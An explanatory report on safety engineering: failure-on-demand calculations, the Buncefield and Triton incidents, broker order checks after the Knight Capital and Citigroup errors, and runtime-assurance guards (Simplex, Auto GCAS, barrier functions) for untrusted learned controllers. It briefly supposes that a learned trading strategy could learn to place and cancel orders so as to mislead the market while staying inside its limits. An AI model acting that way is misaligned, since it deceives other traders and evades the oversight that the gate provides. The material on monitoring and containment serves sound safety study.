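The formula holds only if tests find every fault and the plant repairs it quickly. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, give the example of a fire detector in the wrong place, which can pass every test and still not respond to a real fire. They add a separate term for failures that tests do not reveal, which more frequent testing does not reduce. If this term were 10⁻³ for the level sensor, monthly tests would bring the total down only to about 1.4 × 10⁻³.

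The formula also needs a value for the failure rate, λ. For common equipment, engineers can take one from service records such as the *PDS data handbook* (2021), published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. This works for parts that wear out or break at random. A programming mistake has no comparable rate, because the program gives the same wrong answer every time the same conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore deals with software mainly by prescribing development methods, which get stricter at higher SILs. A trained network's mistakes are closer to programming mistakes than to wear or random breakage.

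### Two sensors or three

With two sensors, the plant can trip when either one reports a high level. Engineers call this one-out-of-two voting. It misses a high level only when both sensors have failed.

Squaring the single-sensor figure gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is slightly too low. If the plant tests both sensors on the same day, each is most likely to be broken late in the year, so their hidden failures tend to overlap. The chance that a given sensor has failed by time t after the test is about λt, and the chance that both have is (λt)². Averaged over the year, this comes to (λT)²/3, whereas the square of the average is (λT)²/4. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, accordingly multiplies the square by 4/3:

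4/3 × (4.4 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵

This still leaves out common-cause failures. The same sludge might block both sensors, or one technician might miscalibrate both. Engineers usually represent this by a fraction β, the share of dangerous undetected failures that have a common cause. With β at 5%, the shared part is:

0.05 × 4.4 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁴

The total is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, and nine-tenths of it comes from failures that affect both sensors together. An engineer who assumed the sensors fail independently would have underestimated the risk almost tenfold. The second sensor is still worth having, since it cuts missed demands by a factor of about 18.

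Adding a third sensor of the same kind, with any one of the three able to trip the plant, makes the independent part negligible, at about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. The shared part only halves under the method that Lundteigen and Rausand describe. The money would probably be better spent on a second sensor that works on a different principle and has its own connection to the tank. Testing the sensors at different times helps a little, but NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, cautions in its course material that independent testing is not the same as independent components.

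In a one-out-of-two system, either sensor can shut down the plant by mistake. If each gives a false signal once in ten years, the plant trips for no reason every five years. Each false trip interrupts production, and after several, people may be tempted to override the system. HSE wants companies to authorise, record and review such overrides. Requiring both sensors to agree would nearly eliminate false trips but roughly double the chance of missing a real demand compared with a single sensor.

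Two-out-of-three voting is the usual compromise, because it prevents a single false signal from tripping the plant and still allows a trip when one sensor is dead. Groot gives its probability of failure on demand as 4 × PFD² + 2β × PFD, where PFD is that probability for a single sensor. The common-cause term, 2β × PFD, is twice as large as for a pair because the system fails if a common cause disables any two of the three sensors.

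| Arrangement | Independent failures | Shared failures (β = 5%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | none | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| One-out-of-two | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two-out-of-three | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Compared with one-out-of-two voting, the plant has far fewer false trips, but it pays for an extra sensor and misses about twice as many real demands. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a shutdown costs and how bad the accident would be.

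### The weakest stage sets the result

The sensors, the logic solver and the valve must all work to keep the tank safe, so when their failure probabilities are small, engineers add them to estimate the probability that the whole system fails.

A safety function might combine the one-out-of-two sensor pair, at 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, with a logic solver at 10⁻⁴ and a single shut-off valve that has a dangerous undetected failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and is also tested once a year. (The logic solver and valve figures are illustrative.) The valve's probability of failure on demand is 1.75 × 10⁻², which brings the total to about 1.8 × 10⁻². The function therefore reaches only SIL 1, although the sensors and the logic solver would each reach SIL 3 on their own. With a single sensor, the total would have been 2.2 × 10⁻², so the second sensor made very little difference.

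Adding a second valve in series, so that closing either one stops the flow, helps much more. If common causes again account for 5% of failures, the probability of failure on demand is about 1.3 × 10⁻³ for the two valves together and 1.6 × 10⁻³ for the whole function, which is within SIL 2.

HSE says actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip. It recommends fail-safe valves and suggests moving them partway during normal operation. This can reveal a stuck valve without stopping the plant, but it does not replace a full proof test. A company should not assume that a valve designed to regulate flow can also shut it off completely.

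When a chemical reaction needs continuous cooling and stirring to stay safe, HSE counts the pumps, power and stirrer as part of the protection and advises measuring their effect as directly as possible. For example, a sensor that measures the stirrer's torque will detect that the blades have fallen off, but one that measures the shaft's speed won't.

### Buncefield: an independent switch that could not trip

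Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. The resulting explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the regulators' report on the underlying causes, describes a tank with the separation that this section recommends. An automatic gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room and operated three alarms. An independent switch, set above the highest of these alarms, was supposed to sound its own alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

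At 03:05 the gauge stuck while the tank went on filling. All three alarms used its reading, so none sounded. The supervisors normally relied on the alarms to know when to act. The switch didn't respond either, and at 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. It formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

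The switch failed because the padlock for its test lever was missing. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and the horizontal position was for normal use. A third, lower position disabled the switch when it was used to detect high levels. This position existed only because the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, also sold the switch for detecting low levels. The padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but TAV did not make this clear to the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it. After each periodic test, the lever either stayed in the disabled position or could fall into it.

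In the failure-on-demand formula, every proof test returns the equipment to working order. At Buncefield, the test itself disabled the switch, so testing more often would only have created more opportunities to disable it. A probability of failure on demand of a few in a thousand would have been a fair estimate for the hardware, but useless for predicting what happened that night. Under HSE's guidance, test procedures should set out how staff return a sensor to service and how they verify that they have done so.

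The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called Motherwell. Nobody established why it kept sticking, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. One supervisor had been worried enough about the gauges to ask for a back-up switch.

Comparing the gauge reading with the flow into the tank would have shown that something was wrong. A range check would not have helped, because a constant level is a plausible reading. The official accounts differ on whether the depot had such a comparison. The Competent Authority reports that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data did not match. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says that a function of this kind was already installed but apparently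 not set up correctly for Tank 912.

The gauge and the switch were physically independent, and neither failure caused the other. But the same contractor looked after both, the same supervisors worked around their faults, and the same managers failed to keep track of either. The Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge made the depot more dependent on the switch, and that the often inoperable switch made it more dependent on the gauge. Each device's faults could look acceptable to someone who assumed that the other device was working. In 2004 the depot kept Tank 912 in use for about three months although staff knew that its previous switch did not work.

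The site's auditors checked whether systems existed, but not whether anyone used them or whether they were effective. The control screens also showed a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but it had never been connected, and several supervisors didn't know this.

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) put a systematic assessment of SIL requirements first. A SIL calculation alone would probably not have revealed the missing padlock. The standards' wider requirements for installation, maintenance and changes to equipment might have, if the companies had followed them. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, which was a simpler and probably more dependable remedy.

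### Triton: an attack on the safety system itself

In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex model, were there to start a safe shutdown in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers entered the company's ordinary computer network, then the network that ran the plant, and then the safety system. There they installed the Triton malware, which altered the controllers' built-in software in memory and gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system.

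The attackers used the malware in June and again in August. Both attempts triggered an automatic shutdown, according to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, which cites an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. The indictment alleges that the aim was to let the refinery run unsafely while it appeared to operate normally. No court has tested these allegations in the material the department published, but the FBI also attributes the malware to the institute.

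The plant escaped damage partly through luck. According to the FBI, bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, and several of the safety controllers detected it and put the plant into a safe state. The fail-safe design helped, because a controller that ignored internal faults might have kept running. But better-written malware might not have caused a detectable fault.

The plant had a separate safety system with its own controllers, but it could be reached through the plant's other networks. Such a connection may do little harm when failures are random, but it matters far more when an attacker is trying to use it. Extra controllers of the same type also offer limited protection, because malware that works on one can work on the next. Dark Reading's *Indictment against Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm* reports that in the second attack the malware copied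 itself to other Triconex devices within hours.

Probabilities of failure on demand don't cover deliberate attacks. The calculation treats a failure of the protection and a dangerous condition in the plant as unrelated events, which rarely happen together. An attacker with access to both systems can disable the protection first and then create the danger. Any guard has the same weakness if the system it guards, or someone who controls that system, can reprogram it.

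The FBI therefore recommends that plants put safety systems on isolated networks, and use a one-way gateway where other systems need data from the safety systems. The controllers have a physical key switch that determines whether engineers can load new programs. Plants should control who changes its position, and operators should see an alarm whenever it is set to programming mode. Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in a new version of the controller in June 2018, but in 2022 the FBI warned that older versions were still in use.

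## How do brokers and exchanges check orders before they trade?

Stockbrokers check orders much as a process plant's interlocks check commands. In an automated trading system, sensing is the market data, a stream of prices and completed trades from the exchanges. The control logic is the strategy, a program that decides what to buy and sell, and actuation is order entry, which sends the orders to an exchange. Brokers check each order before it reaches the exchange, and they can apply the same limits whether it comes from a person, a hand-written program or a trained model.

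### From market data to a trade

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 30,000 shares that trade at about $20. A single order of that size could push the price up, so the fund's broker uses a program to split it. Traders call the original instruction the parent order and the pieces child orders. The program reads the current price, sends a child order for 300 shares at no more than $20.01, checks how much of it traded, and calculates the next one. This is a closed loop because the program's purchases affect the prices it reads.

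An order has only a few fields: the stock, whether to buy or sell, the number of shares and usually a price limit. Engineers can set limits on these fields without knowing the trading strategy.

The checks have to come before the trade because a completed trade is usually hard to undo. The other party may have resold the shares within milliseconds, and exchanges cancel trades only under narrow rules.

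### What the broker checks

A broker's gate usually combines several checks:

- A price collar rejects orders too far from the current market price. With a 5% collar, an order to buy the $20 share at $22 would not get through.
- A size limit caps the number of shares or the value of a single order, which catches most typing errors.
- A credit or capital limit caps the total amount that a customer, or the broker itself, can have at stake. It should include orders that are on their way but have not yet traded.
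- Duplicate and message-rate checks reject repeated orders, or too many orders in a short time.
- A kill switch cancels all outstanding orders and stops new ones.

Checks on single orders miss a program that repeats a reasonable order too often. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes such a case in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, its 2010 rule on these controls. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Each order is worth $6,000 and has a normal price, so it would pass a price collar and a size limit. A $50 million credit limit would stop the program after about eight seconds, and a message-rate limit could stop it within the first second.

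US exchanges add price bands of their own, under a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). No trade may take place outside the bands, which usually lie 5% above and below the average trade price of the previous five minutes for large companies, and 10% for most others. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains that a 15-second limit state begins when the best bid reaches the upper band or the best offer reaches the lower one. If that bid or offer has not traded or been withdrawn within the 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. Unlike a single broker's gate, the bands apply to everyone's orders together.

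### Who controls the limits

Before the 2010 rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, with no checks on the way. Traders called this "naked" access, and the SEC cited an estimate that it accounted for 38% of US stock trading volume. A broker could be legally responsible for trades that it didn't know about and couldn't stop. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

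SEC Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule, ended this practice. *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an inappropriate price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

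Customers often want fewer and faster checks, so a customer who could change the limits might loosen them when they are most needed. The Triton attackers exploited a more extreme version of this weakness. The rule lets a broker delegate certain regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker, and the delegating broker stays responsible.

According to the National Law Review, SEC staff let brokers use third-party software for these checks if the broker has exclusive control of it and doesn't rely only on the supplier's assurances about how it works. FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, has found firms that relied on suppliers' tools without understanding them, and some that were unsure what their own limits were. Such firms may formally control their checks, but they can't tell whether the checks would stop an order.

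In the European Union, the closest counterpart is RTS 6, a technical standard under the MiFID II directive. It requires firms that use trading algorithms to have price collars, maximum order values and volumes, message limits, and a kill function that can cancel all their unexecuted orders. It also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a staff member turns it back on. A firm that gives customers direct electronic access must ensure that only it can change the limits on their orders. A firm may override these controls to send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, with verification by its risk managers and approval from a designated person. Britain largely kept these requirements after it left the EU.

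Exclusive control prevents customers from changing the limits, but the broker can still set them incorrectly. The broker writes or buys both the trading software and the checks, and it often trades with its own money.

### Knight Capital: the checks were in front of the fault

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router SMARS split parent orders into child orders for the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 a fault in SMARS cost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

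In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares that had traded so that it would stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 engineers moved the counting step earlier in the software and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if it was switched on.

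In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it, a yes-or-no setting in each order. They installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed.

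On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously for each parent order it received. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were complete, but did not send that information to SMARS.

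SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight checked for erroneous orders before they reached SMARS, its order router. The small customer orders were fine at that point, and SMARS created the errors afterward. Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it. Such a check would not depend on the router's logic, since the child orders for a parent order of 300 shares should never buy more than 300 shares in total.

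The other controls failed for different reasons. SMARS had a 9.5% price limit, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. If the position grew at an even pace, it passed the limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, which showed no limits, raised no automatic alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. They also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

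Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on it. The company fixed that system and added the test data to a checklist, but did not consider more broadly how to stop bad orders from other sources. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, in the first enforcement action under the market access rule.

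### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one click

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value. Each unit cost about $7,700, so the order system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the size. But a price feed was unavailable, so the field the trader looked at used a default price of −1. It therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

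Citigroup's order system had hard blocks, which traders could not override, and soft blocks, which they could. It listed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large British financial firms, counts 65 of them as hard blocks. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. Another window then showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

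The FCA's figures show how far the basket got:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Only the hard blocks stopped any of the basket, and they stopped more than half its value. One soft block applied to any basket over $100 million, but because the price feed was missing, it displayed only a message that the basket's value was unavailable. The same sensing fault therefore misled the trader and weakened a check on the trader.

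A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have stopped all the orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the bank had not extended it to London. London's hard limit of $2 billion applied to each order separately. The trader had intended orders averaging about $166,000, so an order thousands of times too large could still pass.

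The trader noticed the error and cancelled the basket about 14 minutes after sending it, but by then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. One European index fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The trading algorithm was set to spread the sales over the whole day, which probably limited the damage more than any of the warnings did.

A control that suspended trading after a large price move was also too loose. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders. FINRA tells US brokers to make sure they reverse such temporary changes.

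People were supposed to provide another layer of checks. One team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. Its members rang other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent its email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. HSE assumes that operators in process plants fail one time in ten. The failure rate is probably higher when software lets a user dismiss hundreds of warnings with one button.

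Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total. The case is also a rare public example of checks that worked. Brokers don't normally publish which orders their checks block, so outsiders mostly learn about the checks when they fail and can't estimate how often they work.

### When the reference price is wrong

A price check also depends on the price it uses for comparison. On the night of 23 January 2023, NYSE staff tried to shut down a backup trading system after maintenance, but sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. An automatic check failed because the backup was still running. Staff attributed the failure to unfinished maintenance and marked the check as resolved.

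The backup then sent out zero-price quotes for 2,824 stocks. NYSE's main system treated any quote for a stock as evidence that its opening auction had taken place, so at 9:30 the next morning it skipped the auction for all 2,824, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026).

The opening auction normally sets the day's first reference price. Without it, the price came from the first leftover orders to match. In 84 stocks this price was so far from the rest of the market that the bands almost immediately halted trading. Staff confirmed that quotes had stayed at the bands long enough to trigger the halts, but did not check whether the reference prices were right. At 9:48 NYSE announced that all its systems were operational, and about 20 minutes later staff discovered the missing auctions. More than 4,000 trades had to be cancelled, and NYSE changed its software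 to keep its own record of which auctions had taken place.

On 3 June 2024 the bands were faulty. The Consolidated Tape Association, whose systems publish them, said a new software release might have caused the problem, according to Global Trading's *Falling like dominoes* (2024). The association switched to a second data centre that still ran the previous version. This worked because the backup, unlike the second elevator aileron computer on the affected Airbus A320s, did not run the suspect software.

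That morning, Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares had been trading at about $622,000 each, then traded at about $185. With a correct reference price, a 10% band would have blocked any trade below roughly $560,000. Fortune (2024) reported that the NYSE later cancelled all the erroneous trades at or below $603,718.30.

The trouble continued after the bands were working again. NYSE halted the stock for nearly two hours, while the published last price stayed at about $185. Many small investors placed orders to buy at any price, apparently expecting to pay about that much. Trading resumed at $648,000, and the price reached nearly $742,000 within 98 seconds. *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (Galik, 2024) blames the design of the bands. Their reference price is an average of recent trades, and there are few to average just after a halt, so it follows the market upwards.

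A steady rise can get past the bands even in normal trading. If a price climbs 3% a minute and trades arrive evenly, it stays only about 8% above its five-minute average, so it could double in less than 25 minutes without touching a 10% band. Like a plausibility check on a sensor reading, the bands can stop a sudden jump but not a slower drift.

The exchanges also refused to cancel the high-priced trades. Their rules allowed them to review trades more than 3% from a reference price, but not trades inside the published bands. Such a review might have caught what the bands missed. Galik, who objects to this rule, is not neutral, since he runs Interactive Brokers, which put its loss at about $48 million in its *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024). But his objection is sound, because two checks give little extra protection if passing one exempts an order from the other.

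### Learned strategies behind the same gate

Knight's bad orders came from old code and Citigroup's from a typing error, but the checks that would have stopped them did not depend on the cause. Rule 15c3-5 likewise sets limits on orders rather than requirements for the strategy that produces them.

XTX Markets, a large electronic trading firm, uses machine learning to forecast prices. Its models may be as hard to inspect as any other neural network, but a broker can reject a $50 million order from a customer with a $10 million limit without inspecting them. Brokers have routinely used this containment approach for years, and developers are now trying something similar with spending limits for software agents.

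Trading suits this approach unusually well. An order has a simple format, and a broker can measure much of the potential harm in money and add it up. Blocking an order usually leaves the market as it was, but a car keeps moving after a steering command is rejected. A guard for a physical system has to meet stricter conditions to be effective regardless of how the controller works.

The gate also does not prevent some harms, which other controls must address. A learned strategy might learn to profit by placing orders and cancelling them before they trade, which misleads other traders about supply and demand. Each order could have a normal price and size, so detecting this requires someone to examine the pattern over time. For this reason, the market access rule requires brokers to give their surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. A strategy can also lose money steadily while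 staying within the gate's limits.

### Harm in total, and harm from blocking

A broker can add up its own orders, but not those of its competitors. If 50 firms train similar models on the same market data, a fall in prices could prompt all of them to sell at once, while each stays within its limits. On 6 May 2010, US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. Price bands can slow such a fall in individual stocks, but they take effect only after prices have moved.

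Blocking an order can also cause a loss. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes a case from May 2018, when a client asked Citigroup to transfer 3,516,027 shares from another bank. Citigroup planned to buy and sell that number at the same closing price, so the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction. They found the rejected sale after the auction had ended. Without a matching sale, the purchase pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

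The exchange's check had worked as intended on each order, but neither it nor Citigroup's monitoring software had any information linking the two. Rejecting both orders would have been harmless if staff had then re-sent both or neither.

Kill switches have a similar problem. Traders often sell one asset to offset the risk of another, and a switch that stops them halfway leaves them exposed to price changes. At Knight, an early shutdown would have kept the position small, but the company would still have had to sell what it had already bought. Stopping new orders therefore puts a firm in a safe state only if it has little exposure to price changes.

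A better fallback would block orders that increase the firm's exposure and allow those that reduce it. To tell them apart, the gate needs an accurate record of what the firm owns and owes, including pending orders. Knight's monitoring system gave inaccurate figures on 1 August because it could not keep up with the volume of trades.

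## Can a simple checked component keep a learned controller safe?

When a guard on a moving machine rejects a bad command, it must put another in its place. Engineers therefore pair the guard with a fallback. They call the combination runtime assurance because it keeps the system safe during operation without anyone proving beforehand that the main controller is safe. This can work with a learned controller if engineers know the hazard in advance and have a way to avoid it.

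### The Simplex pattern

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, its original purpose was to let engineers test new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has four parts:

- The high-performance controller runs the system most of the time. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove it safe.
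- The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers have verified. It may do no more than stop the machine.
- The guard monitors the state of the system, and sometimes the proposed command, to determine which controller should be in charge.
- The switch connects that controller to the actuators.

Engineers certify the guard and the fallback in advance. As Phan, Yang and colleagues explain in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the machine then stays under proper control even if the high-performance controller has bugs.

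The guard's rule refers to the state of the machine, not to how the controller works, which makes the pattern attractive for learned controllers that developers retrain often. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out that verification doesn't get harder as the controller gets more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when the controller changes. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself, even with runtime assurance.

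### Acting while the car can still stop

Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The guard checks speed and distance every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.4 seconds to act, so up to half a second can pass before the car slows down. To stop, the car needs:

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

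If the guard steps in 30 metres from the wall, the car hits it at about 51 km/h, even though the car had not yet broken the rule against hitting walls when the guard stepped in. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a safety rule now from the smaller set of states from which the system can keep satisfying it. The guard has to keep the car inside the smaller set.

Even 50 metres is too short if the controller accelerates during the half-second delay. Engineers can't rule this out, because the pattern is meant for controllers they don't trust.

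| Situation at 20 m/s | Before the brakes act | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, steady speed | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| Dry road, controller accelerates at 3 m/s² | 10.4 m | 46.2 m | 56.6 m |
| Wet road (2.5 m/s²), steady speed | 10 m | 80 m | 90 m |

A formula gives the edge of the safe set for a car and a wall, but engineers usually can't write one down for an aircraft above mountains. The guard can instead simulate the fallback from the current state many times a second, and switch to it when the simulated escape only just succeeds. This needs much less preparation but relies on an accurate prediction, and Hobbs and colleagues note that long predictions are more sensitive to noise.

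The same reasoning works for hazards other than collisions. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover that must never run out of power. Its guard reserves enough energy for the rover to turn round and return to the last charging station, even after the worst the controller could do before the next check. In one run the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and arrived with 0.07, so the reserve was barely larger than the trip required. The simulation assumed no errors in position or movement, and a real rover would need a larger reserve to allow for them.

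### Auto GCAS: a guard in service

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

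Hobbs and colleagues use this rescue as their main example of runtime assurance, with a human pilot in the role of the untrusted controller. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover immediately, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It takes over when the path would hit the terrain or enter a safety buffer around it. The F-16 version has only one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up. Engineers could verify such a simple manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training.

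The developers of Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system, ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. If it stayed active after such a failure, a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

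In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, to find out when a rescue counts as interference. The developers concluded from this that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds to spare will not bother an alert pilot, who would already have acted. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the programme's manager as saying that in one early rescue the system activated "at the very last possible second". Starting earlier would leave more room for error, but one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

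The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 rescues and 13 pilots saved. Before Auto GCAS, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground was the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of those deaths to such crashes. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of them.

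This is good evidence that a simple guard with a fixed fallback can save lives in real operation. However, we can't calculate the probability of failure on demand from the number of rescues alone. We also need to know how many times the system should have acted and didn't. Trained pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake, whereas a learned controller might reach the edge of the safe set several times an hour.

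The aviation industry has turned the pattern into a standard, ASTM F3269. ASTM International published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. It describes how to pair a complex function that developers can't assure by the usual methods with a monitor that can switch to a recovery function. Like other ASTM standards, it is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

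### Adjusting the command instead of switching

A guard that can only switch controllers makes abrupt changes. Passengers would dislike a car that either doesn't brake or brakes as hard as it can, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that rapid switching can wear out actuators. A control barrier function lets the guard change the command gradually.

A control barrier function is a formula whose value is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, ignoring the delay, it can be the distance left over after braking:

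h = distance − speed² / (2 × maximum deceleration)

At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the wall, the margin h is 60 − 40 = 20 metres. The guard limits how fast h may shrink, for example to half its current value per second, which is 10 m/s here. At constant speed, h would shrink at 20 m/s, which is too fast. If the car brakes at 2.5 m/s², h shrinks at exactly 10 m/s.

If the learned controller asks for constant speed, the guard therefore changes the command to braking at 2.5 m/s². If the controller already asks for 3 m/s², the guard leaves the command alone. At 20 m/s, the limit depends on the distance as follows:

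| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Strongest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The guard picks the allowed command closest to the requested one, so it interferes smoothly and no more than necessary. This requires more computation, and engineers have to find a suitable formula. For a car and a wall, finding the formula takes a line of algebra, but for complex machines it can be very difficult.

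### Storing an escape plan

Verifying the fallback controller can be as hard as verifying the learned one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use an unverified fallback by checking its plans during operation.

At each step, the main controller proposes one command. A second controller, which may also be a neural network, extends this into a plan by adding commands that should bring the system to a state where it can remain safe forever. For the car, the plan might be "hold speed for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop and stay there". The guard simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the guard stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the guard carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

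So the machine always has a complete escape plan that has already passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the guard never accepts an unsafe one. They acknowledge that safety alone is trivial to guarantee, because a guard could reject every new plan. So they also prove that the main controller keeps full control if its actions always leave a safe escape plan possible, the second controller always finds one, and the guard accepts every safe plan.

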